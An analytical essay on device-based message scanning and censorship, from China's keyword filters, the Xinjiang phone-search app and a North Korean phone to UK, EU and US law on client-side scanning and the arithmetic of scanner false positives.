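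### Why WeChat does not need a scanner

WeChat, the dominant chat app in China, lacks end-to-end encryption, so its owner, Tencent, can check messages on its servers without needing a word list on the phone.

Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) tested WeChat's filtering with accounts registered in China, Canada and the United States, using 26,821 keywords from other Chinese apps. In group chats, WeChat blocked some words only when they appeared together. A message containing "six four", "student" and "democracy movement" was blocked, but each of those terms got through alone. The same filter would have blocked a student born on 4 June who mentioned reading a book about democracy movements. WeChat used to tell users when it stopped a message for legal reasons, but by June 2016 it notified neither the sender nor the recipient. The filter applied to accounts registered with mainland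 Chinese phone numbers, even when their owners were abroad.

Censoring on a server also helps the censor because researchers cannot extract the list of banned words. They have to guess which words are on it, send them and see what arrives. They can still tell whether an app filters on the device or on the server. Knockel and colleagues sent a forbidden word such as "falun", then a harmless near-copy, "galun", and compared the network traffic. If both words leave the device in a similar way but only "galun" arrives, the server is doing the filtering. They found that three other Chinese video platforms filter on the server.

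Sina UC may also have moved its filtering from users' computers to its servers. In September 2012, four of the five keyword lists on users' computers shrank to one keyword each, but Crandall and colleagues could not see whether the servers had started filtering instead. A company that can read messages on its servers may still prefer to filter on the device, perhaps to save computing, but it does not have to.

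Encryption prevents a service from filtering messages on its servers, so the filter has to run on users' devices. TOM-Skype worked this way, which makes it the closest precedent for the scanning that governments now want in encrypted services. Its makers still advertised the program as encrypted, but they built the filter into the copy on each user's device.

### From one app to the whole computer

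In May 2009 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told manufacturers to install a filter on every new PC sold after 1 July, according to OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*. The program's full name, Green Dam Youth Escort, suggested that it was for protecting children. Li, Chan and colleagues trace its image filter to a company that specialised in recognising pornography, and its text filter to a spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

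Outsiders examined the program before the deadline. *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009) reported that it blocked politically sensitive material as well as adult content, and that it had security holes that would let any website a user visited take control of the computer. According to the OpenNet Initiative, Chinese activists tested the filter and found that it worked in Internet Explorer and Google Chrome but not in Firefox. By late July, bugs and widespread protests had delayed the national rollout, according to Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* (2009).

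Green Dam's weakness was partly technical, but users also had to accept a lot at once. They knew about it before it arrived, and those who bought a new PC would have found it installed. A filter can meet much less resistance when it is built into software that people already want to use or need for another reason. Citizen Lab notes that LINE, a chat app from a Japanese company, shipped with a keyword filter that switched on only for accounts with mainland Chinese phone numbers. Other users had the same filter on their devices, but it was inactive.

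A company can also ship an app with a censorship list that is switched off. Everyone attending the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing had to install an app called MY2022, which handled health declarations and chat. *Cross-Country Exposure* (Knockel, 2022) found that others could intercept users' voice audio and files. Business Insider reported that the app also contained a file, "illegalwords.txt", with 2,442 keywords. They included criticism of the Communist Party, references to Tiananmen and the Uyghur words for "Holy Quran". Citizen Lab found the list inactive, but DW's *How the Beijing 2022 app leaves Olympians at risk* reported that the app already had the code to read the file and censor with it. No evidence shows that MY2022 blocked any athlete's message.

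In 2021, Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre similarly reported that a Xiaomi phone sold in Europe could filter content against a list of 449 Chinese terms, including "Free Tibet", and that the company could turn the filter on remotely. The filter was off on European phones, and Xiaomi denied censoring its users' communications. In both cases a list was present, but it is unclear why, since a developer could have reused code from a Chinese product and forgotten to remove the list.

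### Fingerprints and police in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live, the authorities searched phones for files. From 2017 they required residents to install an Android app called JingWang Weishi, roughly "Net Guard". Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App* reports that police enforced the rule by stopping people on the street and checking their phones.

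The Open Technology Fund, an internet-freedom organisation that receives money from the US government, commissioned a technical audit of the version in circulation that autumn. When the owner opened the app, it updated its target list from a server. It then searched the phone's shared storage for 19 types of file, including pictures, recordings, videos and text. It computed each file's MD5 hash, a cryptographic fingerprint, and checked it against the list. If a file matched, the app sent its name, size and hash to the server and displayed an instruction to delete the file. It also sent the phone's number and hardware identifiers, even when nothing matched.

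The app was about as crude as a working scanner could be. It could find only exact copies, so shortening a recording by a second would have defeated it. It ran only while open on the screen, and it sent its reports without encryption.

The police list comes from a 52-gigabyte Xinjiang police database that somebody leaked to the Intercept, an American news outlet, in 2019. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analyses the list, which covers about 50,000 files that the police called "violent and terrorist". The list's fingerprints matched those inside JingWang Weishi, which is good evidence that it is real. All but 29 of them also appeared in a longer list that the New York Times had extracted from Fengcai, an app that police installed on travellers' phones at the border. Cure53, a security company that studied Fengcai under its other name, BXAQ, quotes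 a memo that places the app on the same server as JingWang Weishi and describes its use on foreigners' phones.

The list contained violent material, including beheadings by drug cartels and by Islamic State. But it also contained readings from the Quran, wedding songs, a documentary about the Tiananmen massacre and two episodes of a Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria.

The database also recorded searches, apparently by JingWang Weishi. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, they covered 1.2 million phones in Urumqi, a city of 3.5 million people. There were nearly 11 million searches, or about nine for each phone. They found just over 1,000 different listed files on about 1,400 phones, so roughly one phone in 860 had a match. Human Rights Watch sorted the results in two ways:

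| Kind of material | Share of the roughly 1,000 matched files | Share of the roughly 1,400 flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome content | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Overtly political material | Not given separately | 6% |
| Unidentified | 28% | 48% |

The phone figures add up to more than 100% because one phone could hold several kinds of file. The much-quoted 57% describes the variety of files, so it doesn't show that most flagged people had only religious material. A full recitation of the Quran has 114 chapters, so a few phones could account for many of the religious files. Even so, the police flagged about 170 phones (12% of 1,400) for holding ordinary religious material. About 80 more had political files, such as videos of protests in Hong Kong or an anthem to "East Turkistan", a name some Uyghurs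 use for the region.

It is unclear what happened to the owners of those 1,400 phones, but people could go to prison for having such files. Human Rights Watch had earlier obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees in another part of Xinjiang. About a tenth had been detained for downloading or sharing forbidden recordings and videos, or for being related to someone who had. A former detainee described a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter an audio recording of a religious teaching, which she passed to a friend. The father was sentenced to six years and the daughter to three. None of these accounts establishes that the app found the files, since police in Xinjiang had many other sources of information.

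The version of the app that the Open Technology Fund tested displayed the progress of its scan and listed the files it flagged as dangerous, so Human Rights Watch's description of the searches as surreptitious does not quite fit it. Other versions may have behaved differently. Visible scanning was also useful to the authorities, because a resident who watched the app count through every file on the phone would have good reason to delete a sermon before the next check.

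### North Korea's corrected vocabulary

Late in 2024 Daily NK, a news organisation in Seoul, smuggled a smartphone out of North Korea, and the BBC later obtained it. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) summarises the BBC's findings. When the user typed "oppa", which means "big brother" but is also South Korean slang for a boyfriend, the phone changed it to "comrade" and then warned that "oppa" could only describe siblings. The phone also replaced the Korean word for South Korea with "puppet state".

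The phone also took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder that the user could see but not open. The authorities could open the folder, but they probably needed the phone in hand to do so, because it had no connection to the global internet.

The phone puts the state's words into the owner's message, the most intrusive response a scanner can make. A recipient who read "puppet state" could not tell whether the sender had chosen the phrase. But everyone in the country could know about the substitution, so nobody would need to take the phrase as the sender's opinion. One phone is not enough to show how many North Koreans have such software or how often officials look at the screenshots.

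### Scanning that is alleged but not shown

There is less evidence from elsewhere. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) surveys device-based controls and argues that governments are using them more. In 2015, for instance, South Korea required phone companies to install a filter on phones sold to people under 19. Its stated purpose was to keep harmful material from minors, and the survey reports no political use of it.

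China's police ministry launched an anti-fraud app in 2021 that warns users about scammers and reports suspicious calls and messages to the police. It can read call logs and collects users' real names and identity numbers. The app was officially voluntary, but some local governments pressured residents and students to install it. Zhang and Sastry say the data could be used for surveillance. That worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the app looks for political speech.

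The same caution applies to Max, a messenger from the Russian company VK. Since September 2025, Russian law has required sellers to pre-install it on new phones and tablets. Critics say the state will use it to monitor people. Max launched without end-to-end encryption, so its operator, like Tencent, can inspect messages on its servers. But neither server access nor the pre-installation rule is evidence that Max scans for political content on the phone itself. The rule does give the state a program on nearly every new phone, whereas China failed to get Green Dam pre-installed that widely.

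### What a capable model would have added

YY and JingWang Weishi ran on the ordinary computers and phones of the 2010s and covered millions of people. Searching a message for a few thousand words or looking up a file's fingerprint takes almost no computing power. A government that is content to block known phrases and files has been able to do so for twenty years.

These systems make mistakes mostly because they match words without regard to meaning. TOM's censors had to add each new way of writing "4 June" by hand, and a protester could get around the entry for the McDonald's in Chengdu by calling it "the burger place on Chunxi Road". A language model on the device could apply one written rule against arranging protests and catch many of these variations. It could also have spared the student whose birthday fell on a sensitive date, if the censor wanted it to.

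In Xinjiang, an AI model could have recognised a sermon or protest video that was not on the police's list. This would not have made the searches fairer, because the phone-scanning app JingWang Weishi flagged Quran readings that the police had chosen to list, and a more accurate scanner would have found more of them.

A model could also take over inspections that people still do by hand. According to Human Rights Watch, Chinese police reportedly stopped people and swiped through their phones after the blank-paper protests of 2022. North Korean inspectors have to open screenshots one at a time. A phone that takes a screenshot every five minutes produces 48 in four hours of use. At 500 tokens each, a 1-billion-parameter model on a recent flagship phone could process them all using about 0.2% of the battery, not counting the energy needed to turn the images into tokens. The phone could then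 keep the two or three that an inspector would want to see.

An AI model would have done little to help the police in Urumqi force people to keep an app on their phones. The police needed street checks to enforce this with a simple app, and they would have needed them with a more sophisticated one.

Outsiders would also have learned less from a trained classifier. Citizen Lab could publish 183,111 forbidden words because the games stored them as words. A researcher who extracted a classifier from a phone would have a file of numbers, and could find out what it blocked only by testing one message after another, as researchers already have to do with WeChat.

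## What do the UK, the EU and the US now require?

As of 5 December 2026, no law in force in the UK, the EU or the US obliges a company to scan encrypted messages on its users' devices. The UK is the closest to having such a law. Its regulator can already order scanning in private messaging services, and its government has promised a law that would put an image scanner into phones. In the EU, companies may scan unencrypted messages if they choose, and negotiators have not yet agreed on a permanent law. The US Congress is considering a bill that would make it riskier for companies not to scan.

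| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Would it put a scanner on the device? |
|---|---|---|
| UK: technology notices | Power in force; no accredited software announced | Possibly, inside a messaging app |
| UK: blocking nude images on children's devices | Announced; no bill yet | Yes, across the whole device |
| UK: Ofcom's new detection rules | Final; start in February 2027 if Parliament approves | No |
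| EU: interim rules on voluntary scanning | In force until 3 April 2028 | No, they exclude end-to-end encrypted messages |
| EU: permanent regulation | Under negotiation | It depends on the final wording |
| US: STOP CSAM Act | Part of the Senate's defence bill | Not directly |

### Britain's power over messaging services

Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a service to use accredited detection software if Ofcom considers this "necessary and proportionate". The order, called a technology notice, can require a company to find and take down child abuse content, or to prevent people from encountering it.

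Ofcom's power under section 121 covers child abuse content that people send "publicly or privately", which includes WhatsApp messages. It covers terrorism content, the legal category closest to politics, only when that content is public. Ofcom therefore could not use the power to search private chats for a banned group's leaflet, or to search for a call to strike in public or private content.

The Act defines child abuse content by a list of criminal offences, which includes sending sexual messages to a child, so the category covers text as well as images. A notice could therefore require software that interprets text, although no such software has yet passed accreditation.

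The sections of the UK's Online Safety Act on technology notices do not mention encryption, but they require a company to make any design changes needed for the scanning software to work. An encrypted service that received a notice would have to weaken its encryption, scan on the device or leave the UK. In September 2023 Lord Parkinson, the minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, said that Ofcom could issue a notice only where scanning was "technically feasible", a phrase that does not appear in those sections.

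If suitable software does not exist, Ofcom can order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find some, but only for child abuse content. Before ordering a company to use existing software, Ofcom must pay particular attention to freedom of expression, privacy law, journalists' sources and less intrusive alternatives. The Act drops all four requirements for an order to develop software, possibly because software under development does not yet affect anyone's messages. Ofcom would therefore weigh those interests only after the company had built the scanner.

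Before issuing a first notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from an outside expert, warn the company and consider its reply. No judge has to approve the notice beforehand, but the company can appeal. The notice can last up to three years. Ofcom can follow it with another notice with different requirements, for which it must consult the company again but needs no new expert report.

Ofcom cannot yet order any company to use a particular scanner, because it has not announced any accredited software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the government's accuracy standards for such software came into force only in September.

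### Services and devices

On 16 November Ofcom finalised separate rules that will require large platforms to detect abuse images, including previously unseen ones. The rules apply only to content that users share publicly. In encrypted services, companies may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a police report supports, which doesn't require reading the group's messages. Ofcom still acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

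Campaigners had asked Ofcom to require on-device scanning. Ofcom answered that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". This limit matters most for scanners in the operating system. Apple's iOS is not a messaging service, so a notice could hardly require Apple to check every picture that appears on an iPhone. But WhatsApp is a service, even though its app runs on a phone, so a notice might require it to put a scanner inside the app. Martin notes that Ofcom did not rule out on-device scanning and left the question to section 121.

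Ofcom also dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect abuse images. It would have even more reason to doubt software meant to detect sedition.

The British government wants a new law to cover devices. It had been negotiating with Apple and Google since 8 June, when it demanded that they make it impossible for children to take, send or view nude images. On 9 September it announced that the companies had made progress, but not enough, and that it would legislate. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out three principles:

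- Devices must block nude images for everyone under 18 in all their features, including the camera and apps from other companies.
- The filters must be on by default, so that parents do not have to do anything.
- An adult who wants to take, view or send nude images must first prove their age through a robust check.

Although the plan is about children, the third principle would affect every adult too. A phone owner's age is unknown until they prove it, so anyone who refused the check would keep the filter. Like SafeToNet's HarmBlock, the scanner would also have to work in every app, including encrypted ones.

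The announcement covers only the blocking of pictures, and does not propose that phones report what they find to the company or the police. But if Parliament passed such a law, every phone on sale in Britain would need a scanner that could stop the owner from sending something. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said no country had required that before.

The plan is not yet binding. The government promised to introduce the legislation "as soon as possible" and to reconsider the need for it if the companies acted voluntarily. It is also exploring a duty on apps that children use.

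### How the EU's interim rules lapsed and came back

The EU's ePrivacy Directive normally forbids companies to inspect electronic messages without users' consent. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception that let messaging companies choose to keep looking for child abuse. The exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted to extend it for two years.

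The European Parliament first asked for a shorter and narrower extension. Its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* lists two conditions from its position of March 2026. Companies could look for new abuse images or grooming only in targeted cases, after a concrete report. Software that scanned text could detect only suspicious patterns and had to be unable to "deduce the substance of the content", which the 2021 rules already required. A keyword filter could meet the second condition, but a language model would probably fail it.

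Parliament failed to reach an agreement with the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. According to the European Parliament's record of the vote (2026), Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March, and the exception lapsed after 3 April.

When the proposal returned for a second reading on 9 July, members voted 314 to 276 to reject the Council's position. But rejection at that stage requires a majority of all 720 members, including those who are absent. The opponents were 47 votes short of the 361 they needed, so the scanning rules survived. A later attempt to reject the amended text failed by 276 votes to 286, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*.

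Parliament amended the text to exclude communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The three tenses matter for on-device scanning because "will be" covers messages scanned on the sender's phone before encryption, and "has been" covers messages scanned on the recipient's phone after decryption. If the exclusion had covered only messages in encrypted form, a company could have argued that its scanner never read messages in that form.

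France called the wording very broad and expressed deep concern about it in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2026), the record of the governments' vote. It accepted the amendment so that companies could start reporting again, but asked that the permanent law be kept clearly separate. It also did not want to pre-empt the findings of a Commission expert group on encryption, which are due in November.

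The governments completed the adoption on 23 July. Every delegation except Hungary voted in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028. Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* explains that platforms may again scan messages for known abuse images, even when they have no reason to suspect the user, and may analyse text for signs that someone intends to commit abuse.

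The ePrivacy Directive's ordinary rule of confidentiality still applies to encrypted messages. The directive also requires anyone who wants to read information stored on a person's device to get that person's consent, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. This makes on-device scanning even harder to justify, because few users could be said to have asked for a search of their photographs.

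### The dispute over a permanent EU law

The Commission proposed a permanent regulation in May 2022. It would have let authorities order companies to search for abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages, which would have meant on-device scanning. Critics called the proposal "Chat Control".

Both bodies that have to approve the law rejected that part of it, but in different ways. Paulic recounts in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* that in 2023 Parliament kept compulsory searches but wanted a court to authorise each one, and only against users already linked to abuse offences. The Council took until 26 November 2025 to agree on a position. Euronews (2025) reported that, after several failed attempts by other governments, Denmark won support for a compromise that removed compulsory scanning and the scanning of end-to-end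 encrypted messages. Platforms could still choose to scan unencrypted messages.

Parliament therefore wants compulsory searches of a few people, while the Council wants voluntary searches of everybody. Magnus Brunner, the EU's home affairs commissioner, said he was disappointed with the Council's version and preferred Parliament's.

Negotiations began on 9 December 2025. The sixth round ended in September 2026 without agreement on private chats, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). By late November the two sides had provisionally left encrypted content out of the law, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about whether companies could look for new images and grooming, and whether a judge had to approve searches.

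Ireland held the Council's rotating presidency and wanted to finish on 8 December. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable described in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the Irish were considering an approach to the leaders of Parliament's political groups, bypassing its negotiators. The Irish presidency denied having contacted the group leaders. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said that Parliament was holding firm because any text that allowed mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court.

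A second leak reopened the dispute over encryption. On 1 December the French news outlet Contexte published an Irish draft, dated 27 November, that would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that the change could permit on-device scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org.

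The warning is plausible. In its 2025 position, the Council had stated that the regulation must not "weaken, circumvent or otherwise undermine" encryption, and checking a message just before encryption is an obvious way to circumvent it. Without an explicit exclusion, a company could argue that the message was still unencrypted when its software read it. But the draft would only permit such scanning, not require it. Signal could continue to refuse, while Meta, which already scans unencrypted messages voluntarily, would have to decide whether to extend its checks to WhatsApp.

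Nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer (2026) published their appeal in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* the day before the governments' ambassadors were due to vote on a new negotiating mandate. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent campaigner against the proposal.

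The ambassadors met on 2 December. Reuter reported the meeting that afternoon but mentioned no decision, and thought it far from certain that the negotiators would finish on 8 December. One idea under discussion was to combine voluntary scanning of everybody with compulsory searches, which would give each side what it wanted. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German campaign group, called this ridiculous because Parliament had offered targeted searches as an alternative to mass scanning.

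### Why the US has not ordered companies to search

US law requires companies to report child abuse material once they know about it, but expressly does not require them to monitor their users or search for it. The STOP CSAM Act would put more pressure on companies. In July, Senator Josh Hawley had the bill added to the Senate's version of the annual defence act, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) expected a vote in the second week of December and objected that attaching the bill to a defence act would sharply limit debate.

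As introduced in 2025, the bill would let victims sue companies that knowingly or recklessly host abuse material, but it would not order anyone to scan. Offering encryption could not by itself make a company liable, but a court could consider it as evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group Mullin writes for, regards the bill as a threat to everyone who uses encrypted messaging. To avoid the cost of lawsuits, a company that feared being called reckless might scan on the device or stop offering encryption.

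Congress has a practical reason not to order searches outright. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private messages. It does not restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. But if the government compels the search, the company acts as the government's agent, and a court may exclude the evidence from a trial, which could help some offenders go free.

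The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private search even if the government did not order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. The court then upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure. That reasoning is unlikely to justify scanning for criminal evidence, since in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) the court refused to extend it to a hospital that tested pregnant patients for drugs and gave the results to the police.

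In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court decided that NCMEC, though formally a private charity, counted as part of the government or as its agent. The internet company AOL had found that one of four pictures attached to an email matched a known hash. NCMEC then opened the email and all four attachments, and the court ruled that this was a government search. Such cases give prosecutors a reason to want scanning to stay voluntary.

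### Would the courts stop a scanner that only blocks?

All this assumes that somebody sees what the scanner finds. A scanner that blocks a message without reporting it to anyone produces no evidence for a court to exclude. Rules against censorship and general monitoring would cover such a scanner more reliably than privacy law.

The leading European privacy case is *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for all its users. The court agreed that the obligation to decrypt risked weakening encryption for everyone, and found it disproportionate. It held that Russia had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights,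 which protects private life and correspondence. The UK and every EU member state are parties to the Convention.

The court in *Podchasov* was concerned about a measure that would expose millions of people in order to reach six. Putting a scanner that reports what it finds on every phone raises the same concern, even though a government could argue that the scanner decrypts nothing and leaves the encryption intact. *Podchasov* is therefore a strong argument against such a scanner, though not a ruling on one. It is a weaker argument against a scanner that only blocks, because no official would learn anything from the messages.

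Article 8 also protects the freedom to correspond. In *Golder v. United Kingdom* (1975), the authorities had refused a prisoner permission to contact a solicitor, and the court described preventing someone from even starting a correspondence as "the most far-reaching form" of interference. Silent blocking also prevents correspondence from starting. The government could still try to justify it, because Article 8 allows interference that is lawful and necessary in a democratic society. It could probably justify blocking a list of verified abuse images, but hardly a list of protest slogans.

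Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a more direct obstacle. It forbids governments to impose a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, whether or not the monitoring leads to a report. In *Scarlet Extended v. SABAM* (2011), decided under an earlier version of the rule, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Belgian music-rights society's demand that an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic to block copyrighted files. One reason was that the filter might not distinguish properly between lawful and unlawful content and could block legitimate communication.

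The rule does not stop a company from scanning voluntarily, and it may not cover Apple or Google when they act as makers of operating systems rather than as intermediaries. Courts can also order companies to look for specific items. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed an order to remove posts identical or equivalent to one that a court had found defamatory. That ruling makes a hash list easier to defend than a classifier that has to assess every new message.

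The EU could also pass a regulation making an exception to the ban, but the exception would still have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Schrems v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, a violation that no public interest can justify. A scanner that never reports would avoid that absolute limit, so the court would have to weigh its benefits against its harms.

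American law is strictest about prior restraint, the official suppression of speech before it reaches anyone. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. It could not ban books, but distributors withdrew the titles, and the Supreme Court treated this as censorship. The Court wrote that any system of prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". The same reasoning would apply if officials pressed a phone maker to block messages about a strike. Free speech protections do not cover abuse images, so a filter that recognised only those would be much easier to defend. The constitutional rule restrains only the government, so it would not apply if Apple blocked political messages entirely on its own initiative.

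The Fourth Amendment is less certain to help. The Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) that a police dog's sniff of a lawfully stopped car was not a search, because it could reveal only illegal drugs. A government might make the same argument for a scanner that detects only illegal images, but it could not do so for one that detects lawful political messages. A phone's owner could also cite *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the court found that police had carried out a search by attaching a tracking device to a car. Compulsory software on a phone might count as a similar intrusion.

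The European Convention allows some prior restraint, but the Strasbourg court demands "the most careful scrutiny" of it. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites to suppress one page, which cut off a student's unrelated academic website. The Strasbourg judges required tight legal control over the scope of such blocks and effective review by a court. Britain's planned nudity filter could face a milder version of this objection, because it could also block lawful images such as paintings and medical photographs, although adults could lift the block by proving their age. If British judges found that the law violated the Convention, they could only declare it incompatible, and Parliament would decide whether to change it.

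Someone also has to bring the case, which is hard when the blocking is silent. The Strasbourg court has partly solved this problem for secret surveillance. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let a journalist challenge Russia's phone-interception system without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. American courts are stricter. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so soon. A phone owner who only suspected silent blocking could face the same difficulty until a researcher reverse-engineered the software.

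## How often would a scanner be wrong?

A judge reviewing a compulsory scanner would want to know how many lawful messages it stops. That depends on the detection rate (the share of targeted items the scanner catches), the false positive rate (the share of innocent items it wrongly flags), and the base rate (the share of all items that are targeted). A maker can measure the first two in a laboratory, but the base rate depends on what people write.

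### Rare targets

Suppose people send 100 million messages a day through a service, and 1 in 100,000 is the kind the scanner is meant to find. That makes 1,000 targeted messages and 99,999,000 innocent ones. A scanner with a 98% detection rate finds 980 of the targeted messages. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags about 2 million innocent messages, so only about 1 flag in 2,000 is correct.

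The share of flags that are right is called precision. With detection rate d, false positive rate f and base rate b:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The table repeats the calculation for better scanners. Its last column assumes that a person sends 50 messages a day.

| False positive rate | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision | One person's innocent messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
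| 2% | About 2 million | 980 | 0.05% | One a day |
| 0.1% | About 100,000 | 980 | 1% | One every 20 days |
| 0.001% | About 1,000 | 980 | 49% | One every five and a half years |

When the target is rare, half the flags are right only if the false positive rate is about as low as the base rate. SafeToNet reports a false positive rate of 0.54% for HarmBlock, which would be more than 500 times too high for a target this rare.

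A maker could truthfully call the scanner in the first row "98% accurate", because accuracy usually means the share of all items that the software sorts correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate on the same messages. Testing the scanner on equal numbers of targeted and innocent messages could also mislead, because 98% of its flags would be right in the test, compared with 0.05% in use.

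The European Commission quoted figures of this kind when it proposed compulsory scanning in 2022. Its impact assessment put the accuracy of Microsoft's grooming detector at 88%, meaning that reviewers dismissed 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged. The assessment also cited a classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection charity, that found 80% of the abuse images in a test set with 99.9% precision. If half the images in such a test were abuse images, the classifier's false positive rate would be about 0.08%. If only 1 in 100,000 images were abuse images, its precision would fall to about 1%.

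### Waiting for several matches

Requiring several matches before flagging an account can reduce a scanner's mistakes. Under the plan Apple announced in 2021, the company could not have examined an account's matches until there were about 30 of them. Apple compared 100 million innocent photographs with NCMEC's list and got three false matches. It then assumed a much higher error rate, one in a million, and photo libraries larger than any customer's. On those assumptions, it said, a threshold of 30 matches would keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion per year.

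The arithmetic is simple if false matches are independent, meaning that one makes another no more likely. An account with n innocent photographs can expect λ = n × f false matches. When λ is small, the chance of getting k or more is roughly:

P(k or more) ≈ λᵏ / k!

At one false match per million photographs, an account with 100,000 photographs would have an expected 0.1 false matches (λ = 0.1). The chance of at least one is about 1 in 10, of two or more about 1 in 200, and of three or more about 1 in 6,000. The chance of 30 or more, which was Apple's threshold, is less than 1 in 10⁶², a very large margin for an account of this size.

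But real photographs are not independent. A parent may take 30 pictures of the same scene in a minute. Their perceptual hashes will be nearly the same, so if one happens to match the list, the others probably will too. If one account in a million contained a burst that falsely matched, the error rate would be a million times what Apple promised.

A mistake in the target list also affects everyone who has the wrongly listed file. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes a notice in which the BKA, Germany's federal police, told a hosting company that two addresses on its server contained child abuse material. One led to a video of the composer Hans Zimmer at work and the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. The BKA said it collected links automatically from criminal platforms, and withdrew the notice after a journalist asked about it. No phone scanner was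 involved, but if the fingerprints of those files had been on a scanner's list, every phone with a copy would have produced a match, however accurate the hashing.

Waiting for several matches cannot help a scanner that has to decide on each message before it leaves the phone. With a threshold of 30, the first 29 announcements of a demonstration would go out, and one might be enough to draw a crowd. A second classifier could instead check each flag. If both classifiers had the error rates in the first row of the table and made their mistakes independently, false flags would fall from 2 million a day to 40,000, alongside 960 true ones. But two models trained on similar text tend to misclassify the same sentences. If the second repeated half of the first one's mistakes, a million false flags a day would remain.

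A scanner that reports people can wait until someone has been flagged several times. If each person sends 50 messages, 100 million messages come from 2 million people. Suppose that 100 of them are organisers who each send ten of the 1,000 targeted messages, and that the police look only at people with ten or more flags in a day. Even with a 2% false positive rate, the police would find about 91 of the 100 organisers and wrongly pick out one innocent person every ten days. A scanner far too inaccurate to block the targeted messages could therefore still be good at finding the people who send them.

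This calculation also holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose one person in a thousand writes about politics for innocent reasons, as journalists and history teachers do, and the scanner wrongly flags 30% of what they send. The overall false positive rate would barely change, but about 1,900 of these 2,000 people would pass the threshold every day, roughly twenty times the number of organisers.

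### How often are real reports wrong?

The best-known mistake by a scanner for abuse images happened in San Francisco in February 2021. The New York Times reported the next year that a father had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where the company's software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for the account's contents and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google would not restore the account.

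The photographs were new, so a classifier must have found them. It may have correctly identified what they showed, but it could not determine why the father had taken them, and Google's human reviewers did not correct the mistake.

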